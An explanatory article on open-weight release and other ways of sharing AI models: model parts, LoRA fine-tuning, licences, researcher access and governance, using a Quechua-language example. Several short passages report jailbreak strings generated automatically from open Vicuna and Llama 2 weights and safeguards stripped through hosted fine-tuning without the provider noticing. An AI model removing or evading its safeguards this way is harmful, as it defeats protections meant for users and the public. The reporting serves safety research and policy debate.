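# Open-source release and other forms of model sharing as routes to wider participation in AI development

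## What it means to share a model, and to take part in building one

Model sharing means giving people outside the developer access to all or part of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The broadest form is open release, in which the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it does. Anyone can then download the weights, run the model and change it. In more limited forms, the developer gives the weights only to a few people it trusts, or keeps them and lets outsiders send requests to the model over the internet. Supporters of open release see it as a way to spread AI development beyond a handful of large companies. Critics reply that some models are too dangerous to release openly, and that outsiders can take part in development by other means.

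Developers decide separately for each model whether to share it. In October 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model for programming and for long tasks that it carries out largely by itself, but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). A developer that wants more people involved in building AI has to decide which parts of a model to share, with whom, and on what terms.

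The argument over that choice is fairly recent. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs of text, and released a much smaller version as the first step of what became a staged release. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications". *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) called the decision unusual in a field accustomed to sharing its models, and reported that academic specialists in language processing mostly disliked it. By 2023 the case for withholding models had become more systematic. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some models of the near future should not be open-sourced, "at least not initially", because outsiders can remove the safeguards from weights they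 hold and nobody can take the weights back.

### The parts of a model

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. A training algorithm, not a programmer, sets these strengths by repeatedly showing the network examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the connections to reduce them. The strength of a connection is called a weight, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Developers usually call weights "parameters" when they count them. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion, of which about 42 billion are active at any one moment, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Two of Apple's most expensive desktop computers, linked together, can hold all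 816 billion.

The weights are useless without some of the other parts. The table below shows what each part lets an outsider do, condensed from a longer guide by Seger and colleagues.

| Part | What it is | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Code that specifies the model's structure: its layers, their connections, the form of its inputs and outputs | Alone, learn how to train similar models; together with the weights, run or further train this one |
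| Weights | The final values of the connections after training | Alone, nothing; together with the architecture, run or further train the model at very low computing cost |
| Inference code | Code that runs the trained model, often with safety filters built in | Use the model directly and build it into a product |
| Training code | Code that sets up the architecture and adjusts the weights during training | Given data and enough computing power, train the model again from scratch |
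| Training data | The text, images or other material the model learned from | Study what went into the model; together with the architecture and training code, train it |

These parts differ in how hard they are to replace. A competent programmer can write new inference code, or have a language model write it, and it need not match the original. The architecture and weights are thus enough to run a model, which is why the dispute over openness is mostly about weights. Some of the other parts save money for people rebuilding the model. Well-chosen hyperparameters, the settings that govern training, spare them an expensive search. Some knowledge is never released because it exists only in the experience of a laboratory's engineers.

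Developers train a model in two broad stages, pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining costs far more, which explains much of the value of published weights. In pretraining, developers feed the network a huge and varied body of data so that it picks up general knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning means training the pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour or skills. A hospital group could fine-tune a general model on radiological images, for instance. Developers themselves fine-tune to make a raw model helpful and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests, commonly by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer.

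Fine-tuning takes a lot of human labour at leading laboratories, but it can be very cheap. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples, which they generated with a stronger model. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the results of pretraining for free and can go straight to fine-tuning. A new model made by altering an existing one is called a derivative model.

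### Open-source, open-weight and fully open

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds. Many of the best come from Chinese companies. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) estimated that without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have outranked the best Western one.

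An open-source model comes with the weights, code, licence and information about the data that people need to use, study, change and share it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, now has a separate definition for AI. Many people use "open source" loosely for any open-weight model.

A model is fully open when its developer has published its weights, training code, training data and documentation. Seger and colleagues give the language model GPT-J as an example. BLOOM, a multilingual language model, also comes with its weights, data and code, but its licence restricts some uses, so Bengio and colleagues rank it one step short of fully open.

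In restricted sharing, the developer decides who gets access or what they may do. With hosted access, the model stays on the provider's computers, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. With vetted access, the provider checks users' identity and purpose, then gives them hosted access to capabilities it withholds from the public. In a gated download, the developer gives the weights to approved recipients, who run them on their own machines. Meta shared the first LLaMA with researchers this way in 2023, and the weights leaked onto the open internet about a week later. A joint project involves outsiders before the model is finished. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step and decides at each step whether to continue.

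The term "open source" comes from software, where it has had a settled meaning since 1998. Programmers write source code as text, so another programmer can read it, find the line that causes a bug, fix it and send the fix back. Someone who has a model's weights can run them, copy them and train them further, but may still not know why the model gave a particular answer. Since the weights contain no faulty line to fix, changing the model's behaviour means training it on new examples and then testing whether that worked.

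The obvious thing to publish for ordinary software is its source code, but a model has several parts that could be published. "Source code" could mean the inference code or the training code, and a developer can release one without the other, or either without the weights. Meta published code for the first LLaMA but limited the weights to approved researchers. In principle, anyone with that code and enough data and computing power could have trained an equivalent model, but in 2023 only large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups could have trained a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at the time.

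### The quarrel over Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, with weights and starting code, free for research and commercial use. Meta (2023) called it "the next generation of our open source large language model" and argued that releasing it would give start-ups and researchers tools they could not afford to build, and that a large community would find and fix problems faster than one firm. The company had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the previous version, which was some evidence of demand.

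Under Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. Fortune (2023) noted that the threshold seemed to exclude a few notable competitors, including Snapchat, which had 750 million. Nobody could use Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any large language model except Llama 2 and its derivatives. Meta also barred many other uses, including weapons development, work with controlled drugs and the operation of critical infrastructure.

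Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* rejected Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source because its licence discriminated against some persons or groups and some fields of endeavour, which an open-source licence may not do. The Initiative accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". It objected only to the name, not to Meta protecting itself from competitors. It opposed limits on use because nobody can know in advance which uses will turn out well. The Linux kernel, for example, runs in medical devices, aeroplanes and rockets because no licence prevented those uses. Even requiring users to obey the law is a problem on this view, since laws differ between countries and some are unjust. A year later, Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* found that the Llama 3 licences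 did not qualify as open source either.

The Initiative was right about the definition. Seger and colleagues agree with it, but they set licences aside and call any model open-source if the public can get its architecture and weights for free. They reason that a licence is hard to enforce once the files are public and will not deter someone who intends serious harm. That approach is sensible for studying misuse but suits the study of participation less well, because licences do bind people who want to build openly and lawfully.

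Some clauses of the license restrict outside developers more than others. The 700-million threshold affects very few companies. The rule against improving other language models affects many more, since distillation is one of the cheapest ways to make a small model good. Under Meta's terms, outsiders could distill Llama models only into other Llama models. Their work would therefore tend to improve models built on Llama, and Seger and colleagues observe that a developer can easily incorporate such improvements into its own products.

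Meta has since changed its wording, at least for its larger models. It calls Muse Spark Open "open-weight" and licenses it on limited commercial terms that let many developers, but not all, use it free. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) still used the looser term, describing Meta as open sourcing the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, when it released them under the permissive Apache 2.0 software licence. The Initiative's complaint about discriminatory terms does not apply to that licence. But releasing weights, under any licence, does not show anyone how Meta trained the model or on what data.

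### Four things people mean by democratising AI

Companies that publish models often describe their purpose as democratising AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found four separate goals behind AI companies' use of the phrase.

Democratising use means making AI tools cheap and easy for many people to use. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, promised that its model would let billions of people create art in seconds, and none of them would need to know how it worked.

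Democratising development means helping a wider range of people contribute to designing and building AI. For example, the start-up Hugging Face, with funding from the French government, coordinated more than 1,000 volunteer developers around the world for a year to build BLOOM, a model that works in 46 languages. Tools that let people assemble a model without writing code serve the same goal. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, defended the release of Stable Diffusion partly on these grounds. He argued that only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam, so they should be able to build for themselves.

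Democratising profits means spreading the money that AI earns. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI firms would bind themselves to give away a meaningful share of their profits in any year when those profits passed a very high threshold, such as one per cent of the world's economic output.

Democratising governance means giving more people influence over whether and how to develop, use and share AI systems. Methods include public hearings and citizens' assemblies. In one version, organisers draw a panel by lot to resemble the affected population, let its members question experts, and ask them for a recommendation. Meta has run pilots of this kind on questions about its own services.

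Progress on one of these goals can leave the others unchanged or set them back. A drug discovery tool is useful to a fairly small group of pharmaceutical researchers, and others could use it to find new poisons. Seger and colleagues point out that a few designated users could run such a tool in a controlled setting while everyone in need received the medicines. This would spread the tool's benefits widely while restricting its use.

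The release of Stable Diffusion shows the sharpest conflict, which is between widening participation in development and widening participation in governance. Mostaque told the *New York Times* that the company trusted the community, as opposed to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". Seger, in *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratisation”?*, found this ironic. By publishing the model without consulting anyone, a single company had decided on everyone's behalf that a tool that can make beautiful pictures, but also damaging fake ones of real people, should be free to all.

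The criticism that a developer decides alone when it publishes a model also applies to any company that keeps one closed. The company can later release the model, though, and a legislature may be able to overrule a decision to withhold it, whereas no one can reverse a publication once copies have spread.

Seger and colleagues conclude that governance should come before the other three goals, because wider use or wider development is good only if the people it affects want it. If those people would rather restrict access to a model, as democracies restrict certain medicines, then restricting it is the democratic outcome. The position is coherent but gives developers limited practical help, because a model that anyone can download affects people in every country, and no body has the authority to speak for all of them.

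### What the work of development consists of

Even within development, "taking part" can mean different jobs. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues distinguished fitting models to new uses, which they called integration, from safety research and from advancing the frontier. They expected open release to help integration most.

Integration ranges from plugging a model into an existing product to retraining it for a specialist task. The simplest cases need only hosted access. The language-learning app Duolingo, for example, built a conversation tutor on a model that OpenAI ran. Other cases require fine-tuning, as when developers adapt a model to legal drafting or to a language with little written material online. Fine-tuning takes suitable examples, some computing power and moderate skill. Seger and colleagues judge that a graduate course in machine learning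 is enough to start, though experience helps when training goes wrong. Methods such as low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, have cut the cost of fine-tuning. Seger and colleagues credit open-source communities that were short of hardware with driving that progress.

Holding the weights matters most to integrators who cannot send data such as medical notes to another company, or who need to test a product exhaustively before relying on it. Good documentation and model size matter to them almost as much. Running Muse Spark Open on a desktop takes two top-end machines, whereas Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, runs on an ordinary computer with one consumer graphics chip, which many more people own.

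The access that safety researchers need depends on their question. Measuring what a model can do, or how often it gives harmful answers, can usually be done by sending prompts through an API and recording the replies. Alignment research, which tries to make models better follow human intentions and values, typically involves changing the model by fine-tuning. Some APIs allow this, but researchers using them may not know facts about the model that affect the result. Seger and colleagues cite a team that wanted to isolate the effect of training a model to follow instructions, but had to leave out a comparison between two OpenAI models because it could not establish whether they shared a base model.

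Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a model. It needs nearly complete access because researchers have to read and alter the model's internal values directly. Seger and colleagues doubted in 2023 that publishing the largest models would help this field much yet, because its techniques were too immature to apply at that scale. Their point that a researcher may have the weights of a very large model but lack the computing power to run it is less dated. A smaller model is no substitute when the question is about abilities that only the largest models have.

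Some safety findings have depended on open weights. One group used the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to automatically generate strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Defenders learned of a weakness common across the industry, but the result was equally available to attackers.

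Advancing the frontier is the most demanding work because it takes computing power, large amounts of good data and experienced people, none of which published weights supply. Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of training a frontier model at $10–100 million in 2023 and cited projections of $1–10 billion within years. Matching an older model gets cheaper quickly. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and by September 2022 an equally powerful model could in theory be trained for $450,000. A developer who waits for costs to fall can rebuild what the leaders had two years before, but by then the leaders have moved on. Distillation cannot directly surpass the best existing model either, as Bengio and colleagues note, because it needs a stronger model to imitate.

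Outsiders can still contribute ideas. Academic groups and volunteers who experiment on published models try a wider variety of approaches than a few companies would, and the companies can adopt the successful ones in their own large training runs. People who develop their skills on open models may later join a laboratory, a regulator or an auditor. People disagree about whether faster progress at the frontier is a benefit, since more capable models can do more harm and regulators need time to prepare. A developer can aim to speed up useful applications, or to get more people checking models for faults, without taking a side in that dispute.

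## What each way of sharing lets outsiders do

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks the options for releasing a model from least to most open: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through an API, downloadable, and fully open. The more open a model is, the more easily outsiders can audit and study it, and the less its developer can control how people use it. Developers can also limit hosted or downloadable models to people they choose, which Solaiman calls gating. Staged release fits the list slightly awkwardly because it is a timetable for moving from one level to another.

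The table below divides the middle of the range into more levels because hosted models differ greatly in what users may do with them. Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing an input.

| Form | What the developer hands over | What an outsider can do | What the developer can see, refuse or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Answers to requests | Prompt the model and build products on its answers | Sees the requests; can block users, cap their requests, and change or retire the model |
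| Hosted fine-tuning | Answers from a version trained on the outsider's examples | Prompt and fine-tune, within limits the provider sets | Also sees the training examples; can reject them or delete the tuned version |
| Research interface | Answers, some internal values, and facts about the model | Also inspect activations and sometimes alter them | Chooses the researchers and the depth of access; can end it |
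| Vetted access | Answers that the public version refuses to give | Prompt the model for an approved purpose | Knows who the users are; can turn them down or cut them off |
| Gated download | A copy of the weights, for approved recipients | Run, inspect, fine-tune and continue training; pass on only what the terms allow | Can turn applicants down; sees nothing after the download and cannot reliably get the copy back |
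| Public weights | A copy of the weights, for anyone | All of the above, and redistribute the model within its licence | Cannot refuse anyone or watch private use; can only stop offering its own copy |
| Fully open release | Weights, training code, training data and documentation | Also trace behaviour to the data and train the model again from scratch | The same as for public weights |

The biggest difference is between vetted access and gated download, because with gated download a copy of the weights leaves the developer's computers. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, pointed out that a file of weights is both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which they can run on suitable hardware to do useful work. A developer that hosts a model lets others use the tool but keeps the information, an arrangement Shevlane called structured access. It requires use controls,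 which govern who may use the model and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop people from getting round those rules by altering the model or building their own.

Publishing a model with something missing works much less well. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often gave offensive replies, so they released it without the final piece of code for producing text. Users could get no text from it unless they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them the complete chatbot. Shevlane concluded that no amount of partial disclosure gives people enough knowledge for the good uses and no more.

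People who are allowed to use a model may still be unable to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) groups the remaining obstacles under resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools and skill) and utility, which includes whether the model works in the user's language. Among the four leading models of early 2025 that it compares, Llama 3.1 officially supported eight languages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet supported 13, and DeepSeek v3 supported more than 70. None of the lists of supported languages included Quechua, which millions of people speak in the Andes.

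Suppose a university group in Peru wants a model that can answer questions from farmers and patients in Quechua. The group has a few thousand sentences with Spanish translations, a larger collection of untranslated text, and interview transcripts that it has promised to keep private. What the group can build from an existing model depends on how the developer shares it.

### Hosted use

A chat app is enough to try out a hosted model. With an API, an outside group could use its own software to send the model 2,000 test questions overnight and score the answers.

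The group could get better answers without training the model by placing worked examples before each question. Shevlane described how a developer could use this method to build a chatbot on GPT-3 that answers only mathematics questions. The software puts a few sample exchanges before the user's question, including one in which the chatbot declines a question about politics. The Peruvian group could supply a glossary, grammar notes and translated sentences. This material affects only the request it is sent with, so the software has to send it every time, and providers usually charge by the amount of text.

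The provider can monitor requests, limit their number, block a user at any time and shut out whole countries. Users see much less. If a medical question in Quechua gets a refusal, the group may be unable to tell whether the model refused or a separate filter stopped the question first. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for people who test models for safety. Persistent outsiders can sometimes work out what a provider hasn't disclosed. Solaiman mentions that people inferred the sizes of the GPT-3 models through OpenAI's API, using a testing tool from the volunteer collective EleutherAI.

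This route lets the group measure how badly the model handles Quechua and work around some of its failures, but not teach it the language.

### How LoRA makes fine-tuning cheap

Teaching the model means fine-tuning it. Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of computation and memory, even with few examples, because the training method adjusts every weight and stores extra numbers for each one. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that work. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) based the method on the hypothesis that fitting a model to a new task changes its weights in only a few independent directions.

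Much of a neural network's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers, x, by a matrix of weights, W, to produce a new list, h. Ordinary fine-tuning changes W itself. LoRA keeps W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

h = Wx + BAx

Take a W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and choose a rank of 8. Then A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, so it condenses the 4,096 incoming numbers into 8. B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and it expands those 8 numbers back into 4,096. Training adjusts only A and B. As *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out, the number of trained values is the rank times the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs:

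- A and B together: 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers
- W: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers

LoRA therefore trains about 0.4% as many numbers as full fine-tuning of the same matrix. B starts out filled with zeros, so BA adds nothing at first and training begins from the original model's behaviour. Afterwards the developer can add BA to W once and for all, since they have the same shape, and the adapted model then runs exactly as fast as a fully fine-tuned one. Alternatively, the developer can store A and B as a small separate file, often called an adapter. (Seger and colleagues describe LoRA as improving small models by training them on the outputs of stronger ones, but that is distillation.)

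Hu and colleagues found that LoRA lost little quality compared with full fine-tuning. On a standard set of eight English language tests, the model DeBERTa averaged 91.1 after full fine-tuning of its 1.5 billion parameters and 91.3 after LoRA training of 4.7 million. LoRA cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. With a rank of 4 and LoRA applied to only two kinds of matrix in the network, the file stored for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

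Those tests were in a language the models already handled well. Hu and colleagues accept that harder tasks need more trainable numbers, and a language that barely appeared in a model's training data is probably a hard task. The Peruvian group might therefore need a much higher rank, and it has plenty of room to raise it. At rank 64, A and B together would still hold only about 3% as many numbers as W, and they would not hold as many as W until rank 2,048.

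### Fine-tuning a model on the provider's computers

With this method, the person who supplies the examples doesn't need a copy of W. The group can upload its translated sentences, the provider can train A and B on its own computers, and the group can then send requests to the combined model. The provider needs only one copy of the original weights for all its customers, plus a small file for each. Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes in this form, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies. The provider can keep W loaded and swap the adapters in and out. One minor drawback is that a provider cannot easily process requests for different adapters together once it has merged an adapter into W, while keeping them separate may make answers slightly slower.

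The start-up Thinking Machines Lab offers hosted fine-tuning through a service called Tinker and also publishes open-weight models. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) lists stages a developer can use before opening a model's weights, including hosted fine-tuning, monitored API access, and vetted access for people who defend computer systems.

Hosted fine-tuning gives the provider more to inspect than hosted use does, because the provider can read the training examples and reject a harmful set. Seger and colleagues note that providers may also restrict the format of the examples or the amount of training, sometimes for commercial reasons. But Longpre and colleagues cite studies in which outside researchers used providers' fine-tuning services to remove a model's safeguards in ways the provider could not detect. Solaiman and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can also remove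 safeguards by accident, so the Peruvian group should check that its Quechua version still refuses what the original refused.

The group's model would now be better at Quechua, perhaps much better, but three problems remain. The first is privacy, since the group cannot upload the interview transcripts without breaking its promise. The second is that language models split text into pieces called tokens. A short, common English word is usually a single token, while longer and rarer words take several. Quechua builds long words out of many suffixes, so a vocabulary designed around other languages tends to split them into many tokens, which makes every sentence slower and more expensive to process. Fixing this requires adding new tokens and then training the model on a large amount of plain text, which services that accept only pairs of questions and answers do not allow. Finally, the group cannot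 give its model to anyone, because its adapter works only with the W it was trained on, and the provider keeps W.

### Research interfaces and vetted access

Some research needs more than a model's answers. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, divided the access that researchers use into five kinds:

- Sampling: sending prompts and reading the output. This can include the scores that the model computes for each token it could produce next, which show what it nearly said.
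- Fine-tuning: ideally with a choice of training methods.
- Inspecting: reading weights, activations and gradients, which are the adjustments that training would make to the weights.
- Modifying: changing internal values and seeing how the output changes.
- Background information: the training data, copies saved during training, and "families" of related models that differ only in, say, size.

Bucknall and Trager reviewed published safety research to see which kinds of model access it had relied on, and interviewed researchers about what they needed. They recommended that developers build research APIs for trusted users. Such an API would show token scores, support fine-tuning, keep old versions running and state clearly which model is answering.

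Developers can give outsiders deeper access without handing over the weights. Shevlane suggested that a researcher could write a program to analyse a model's internals and have the developer run it and return the results. GovAI's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* proposed special logins that give researchers access to more of the model than commercial users get. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) notes that an API can also serve the base model, which is the version before fine-tuning.

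It is harder to settle how much outsiders can see before they could copy the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed the effect of different kinds of access on theft and misuse as an open question, and described existing APIs as too shallow and inflexible for much of the research people wanted to do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treated testing time as a separate aspect of access, alongside access to the model and information about it. A tester with deep access for three days may well learn less than one with ordinary access for three months.

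With a research interface, the Peruvian group could use the token scores to see whether the model had nearly chosen the right suffix or had scored it far below the alternatives. The activations might show whether the model handles Quechua by way of Spanish. If the developer disclosed what was in the training data, the group would also know how much Quechua it included. This information would help the group write a paper and choose better examples for fine-tuning, but farmers and patients would still depend on the provider's service.

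Vetted access changes what the model will do for a user but doesn't reveal any more of its internals. Google, for example, limited which customers could use its image-recognition service to identify the faces of a particular set of celebrities. Shevlane compares such controls to those of laboratories that print DNA to order, which have to screen each order because customers could use some sequences to make weapons. A security researcher whose questions look like an attacker's may be unable to work with a model without vetted access. The Peruvian group would gain almost nothing from it, because their problem is the model's poor Quechua, which vetting wouldn't improve. It might help them slightly if, for instance, the public version declined farmers' questions about toxic pesticides.

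### Downloading the weights

A group that can download the weights doesn't need the developer's help or consent for each experiment. It can run the model on its own premises, so the interview transcripts never leave them. It can add Quechua tokens, continue pretraining on its untranslated text, and then fine-tune the model with LoRA or by updating every weight. It can also read and change any activation. If the model is small enough, the group could install it in a rural clinic with no internet connection. All of this takes suitable hardware and skill, and sometimes costs more than using an API.

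In a gated download, the developer has most of its control before it sends the file. Seger and colleagues recommend that developers vet recipients, keep a record of them, and give each copy of the weights a unique fingerprint where possible. A fingerprint could help identify the source of a leak but would not stop one. Solaiman calls gating an unreliable technical barrier for downloads, because researchers share things with colleagues and the developer cannot monitor this, though she thinks it is still some obstacle. Weights can also leak before their planned publication. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and meant to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

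Researchers have tried to build controls into the model file. Shevlane describes models that perform well only when the user enters a secret key, and models so sensitive to changes in their weights that fine-tuning ruins them. He thinks it is hard to control software on someone else's machine. If such a control did work, it would also shut out the Peruvian group, whose whole purpose is to change the model.

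A gated download makes it harder for the group to share its finished Quechua model. A clinic, a ministry or another university that wants to use the model has to apply to the original developer for the weights. The group could pass on its adapter, if the terms allowed, but only other approved recipients could use it.

Public weights remove that obstacle. The group can publish its Quechua model, subject to the licence, and a group in Bolivia can adapt it to a local variety without asking either the Peruvians or the original developer. The developer cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines. It can take down its copy and ask hosting platforms to do the same, which makes the model harder to find but does not affect the copies people already have.

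Groups like this one now have more models to choose from. Solaiman found that language models released from 2018 to 2022 with fewer than six billion parameters were generally more open, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. That pattern has since broken down, as with Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters.

Even with the weights, the group does not know what data the model was trained on. If the model's Quechua sounds like scripture, the training data may have contained little Quechua apart from Bible translations, but the group cannot confirm this. It also cannot rule out that some of its test sentences were in the training data, which would inflate the model's scores.

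### Fully open release

With a fully open model, the group can search the training data for Quechua, count the documents and see where they came from. It can also remove its test sentences from the data, add better text and train the model again, if it can pay for the computing. If the developer saved copies of the model during training, the group can start from one of those instead of repeating the whole process.

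Full openness can also let people take part before a model is finished. Solaiman counts BLOOM as fully open despite its licence, and more than 30 working groups built it in public, on subjects from assembling the dataset to measuring the carbon footprint. Speakers of a neglected language can do far more at the dataset stage than after training. Published data is also used beyond the model it was made for. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the Pile, a 1,346-gigabyte text collection from EleutherAI, contributed to many later datasets and models, including Meta's LLaMA. Good Quechua text in a popular public dataset might therefore be used to train models whose developers had never thought about Quechua.

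Developers who publish everything else may still withhold their data because it could contain private or copyrighted material. They can also give limited access, for instance by letting people search a dataset or see statistics about it without downloading all of it.

### Independence by permission

All seven forms in the table can help some researchers, but in five of them the developer decides who gets in or what they may do. Critics of restricted sharing object that these permissions shape the research itself. This is called "independence by permission", a phrase from a study of social media. Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, spent three years observing a project in which outside academics and Meta researchers studied the effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 US election. He watched more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41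 interviews.

In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), Wagner said the research was rigorous and trustworthy but did not think others should copy the arrangement. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over study designs and interpretation. But Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let the academics invent new features to test. It refused one team's request for data on who followed whom. After a journal had accepted that team's paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another kind of network data would have been possible. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's staff would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

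Meta also influenced the order of the work. It suggested that the experiments its researchers expected to show the smallest effects be finished first, and the press reported in early headlines that Facebook was not the problem. Those experiments were also the quickest to analyse. Wagner would not say that Meta had done this on purpose, and outsiders could not have told whether it had.

Seger and colleagues apply the phrase to AI. They argue that researchers may not know which permissions to ask for, and that developers have little incentive to reveal everything they know or suspect about their own models. There is some direct evidence that access affects which topics researchers choose. Bucknall and Trager found that researchers had dropped whole lines of work because they could not get suitable access, including some on behaviour that only the most capable models show. Longpre and colleagues,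 drawing on informal discussions among people who test AI systems, described an incentive to study milder problems to avoid losing an account. They also reported a strong impression that knowing somebody at OpenAI helped researchers get into its access programmes. They acknowledge that their sample is skewed, since it leaves out people who were put off such research altogether. Neither source can be used to estimate how much research has been lost, but both give reason to think that some has been.

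The usual response is to have someone other than the developer grant access. Seger and colleagues propose a body with members from several sectors that would decide which researchers get access and how much. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also recommends an independently mediated programme. Longpre and colleagues describe a more detailed version, in which developers would delegate approval to universities, non-profits or a public body such as the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which already distributes computing credits that companies donate. Each partner would authorise its own researchers and be responsible for any misuse that the developer traced to the partner's access keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for Meta's social media data.

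Such a body would deal well with favouritism, because a company could no longer turn down researchers for being critical of it unless it also controlled the choice of partners, which Longpre and colleagues recognise as a serious weakness. The body would do less about the problem Wagner saw with the network data, because it cannot grant access to something it does not know exists. It would need the right to find out what the developer's own staff can do with the model to solve that problem.

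It would also still be a gatekeeper with its own priorities. Solaiman and colleagues warn that choosing researchers by priority area may miss contributions nobody foresaw. A committee set up to reduce catastrophic risks could reasonably rank a Quechua project last, whereas with public weights the project would not need a committee's approval.

Shevlane responds to a related criticism, that structured access concentrates power in AI companies. He argues that governments or civil society bodies could set the rules on access, and that publishing a model spreads power less than people assume. Publication lets people use the technology as they like but gives them no say over how others use it. Those who already have authority, data and money may gain the most, since an employee, for example, cannot use a worker-monitoring system to monitor their boss.

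This argument is stronger for some outsiders than for others. People who want to keep face recognition off their streets need a say over what others do, and being able to download a model does not give them one. The Peruvian group wants to build something, not govern how others use the model, so the freedom Shevlane describes is most of what it needs.

### When a hosted model changes

Outsiders can also lose access to a model without anyone deciding to refuse them. Solaiman and colleagues note that the models and versions offered through an API can change without notice, whereas a group that runs its own copy can keep the same version for as long as it wants. If researchers using an API see a model's Quechua scores rise between March and June, they need to know whether their prompts got better or the provider replaced the model. Others who try to repeat the experiment a year later may find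 that the model is no longer available. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* observes that developers often withdraw older models just when comparing them with newer ones would be useful.

Products face the same risk. When a provider retires the model beneath the group's adapter, the adapter becomes useless, because A and B were corrections to that model's W. The group can train a new adapter on the replacement if it kept its examples and the new model can be fine-tuned, but it has to pay for training again and repeat all its tests before patients can rely on the answers.

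Mozilla asks developers to provide stable versions of their models, as do Bucknall and Trager. A provider could meet much of that request by giving each version a fixed name, announcing retirement dates well ahead, and keeping old versions available to researchers after it stops selling them, but it would then have to keep running models that few people use.

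## What outsiders need besides the weights

A group that runs its own copy of a model no longer depends on a provider, but it has to supply what the provider used to handle. It needs a licence that permits what it plans to do, any data and code its changes require, computers with enough memory to hold the model, and people who can train and test it. The computing for a new model can cost from a few thousand dollars to hundreds of millions.

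### What licences permit

A permissive licence lets people do almost anything with a model. The MIT licence, for example, lets anyone use, copy, change, publish and sell the licensed files, as long as copies keep the copyright notice and licence text. The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash on these terms, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The Apache 2.0 licence is similar but also explicitly grants patent rights. A copyleft licence also permits any use, but people who distribute a changed version must offer it on the same terms.

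Other licences forbid certain uses or users, as Meta's terms for Llama 2 did. These limits can also apply to derivative models. BLOOM's licence, for instance, requires anyone who shares a derivative to impose the same bans on its recipients. Suppose the Peruvian group adapted a model whose licence forbade medical advice. The group would have to work out whether a chatbot in a rural clinic gives medical advice, and so would a Bolivian group building on its work. Neither would have to settle that question to comply with an MIT licence.

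Some developers write their own license terms. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one of the largest open-weight models under a "Kimi K3 License", according to the company's *Kimi K3*, so anyone who wants to use the model has to read that specific license.

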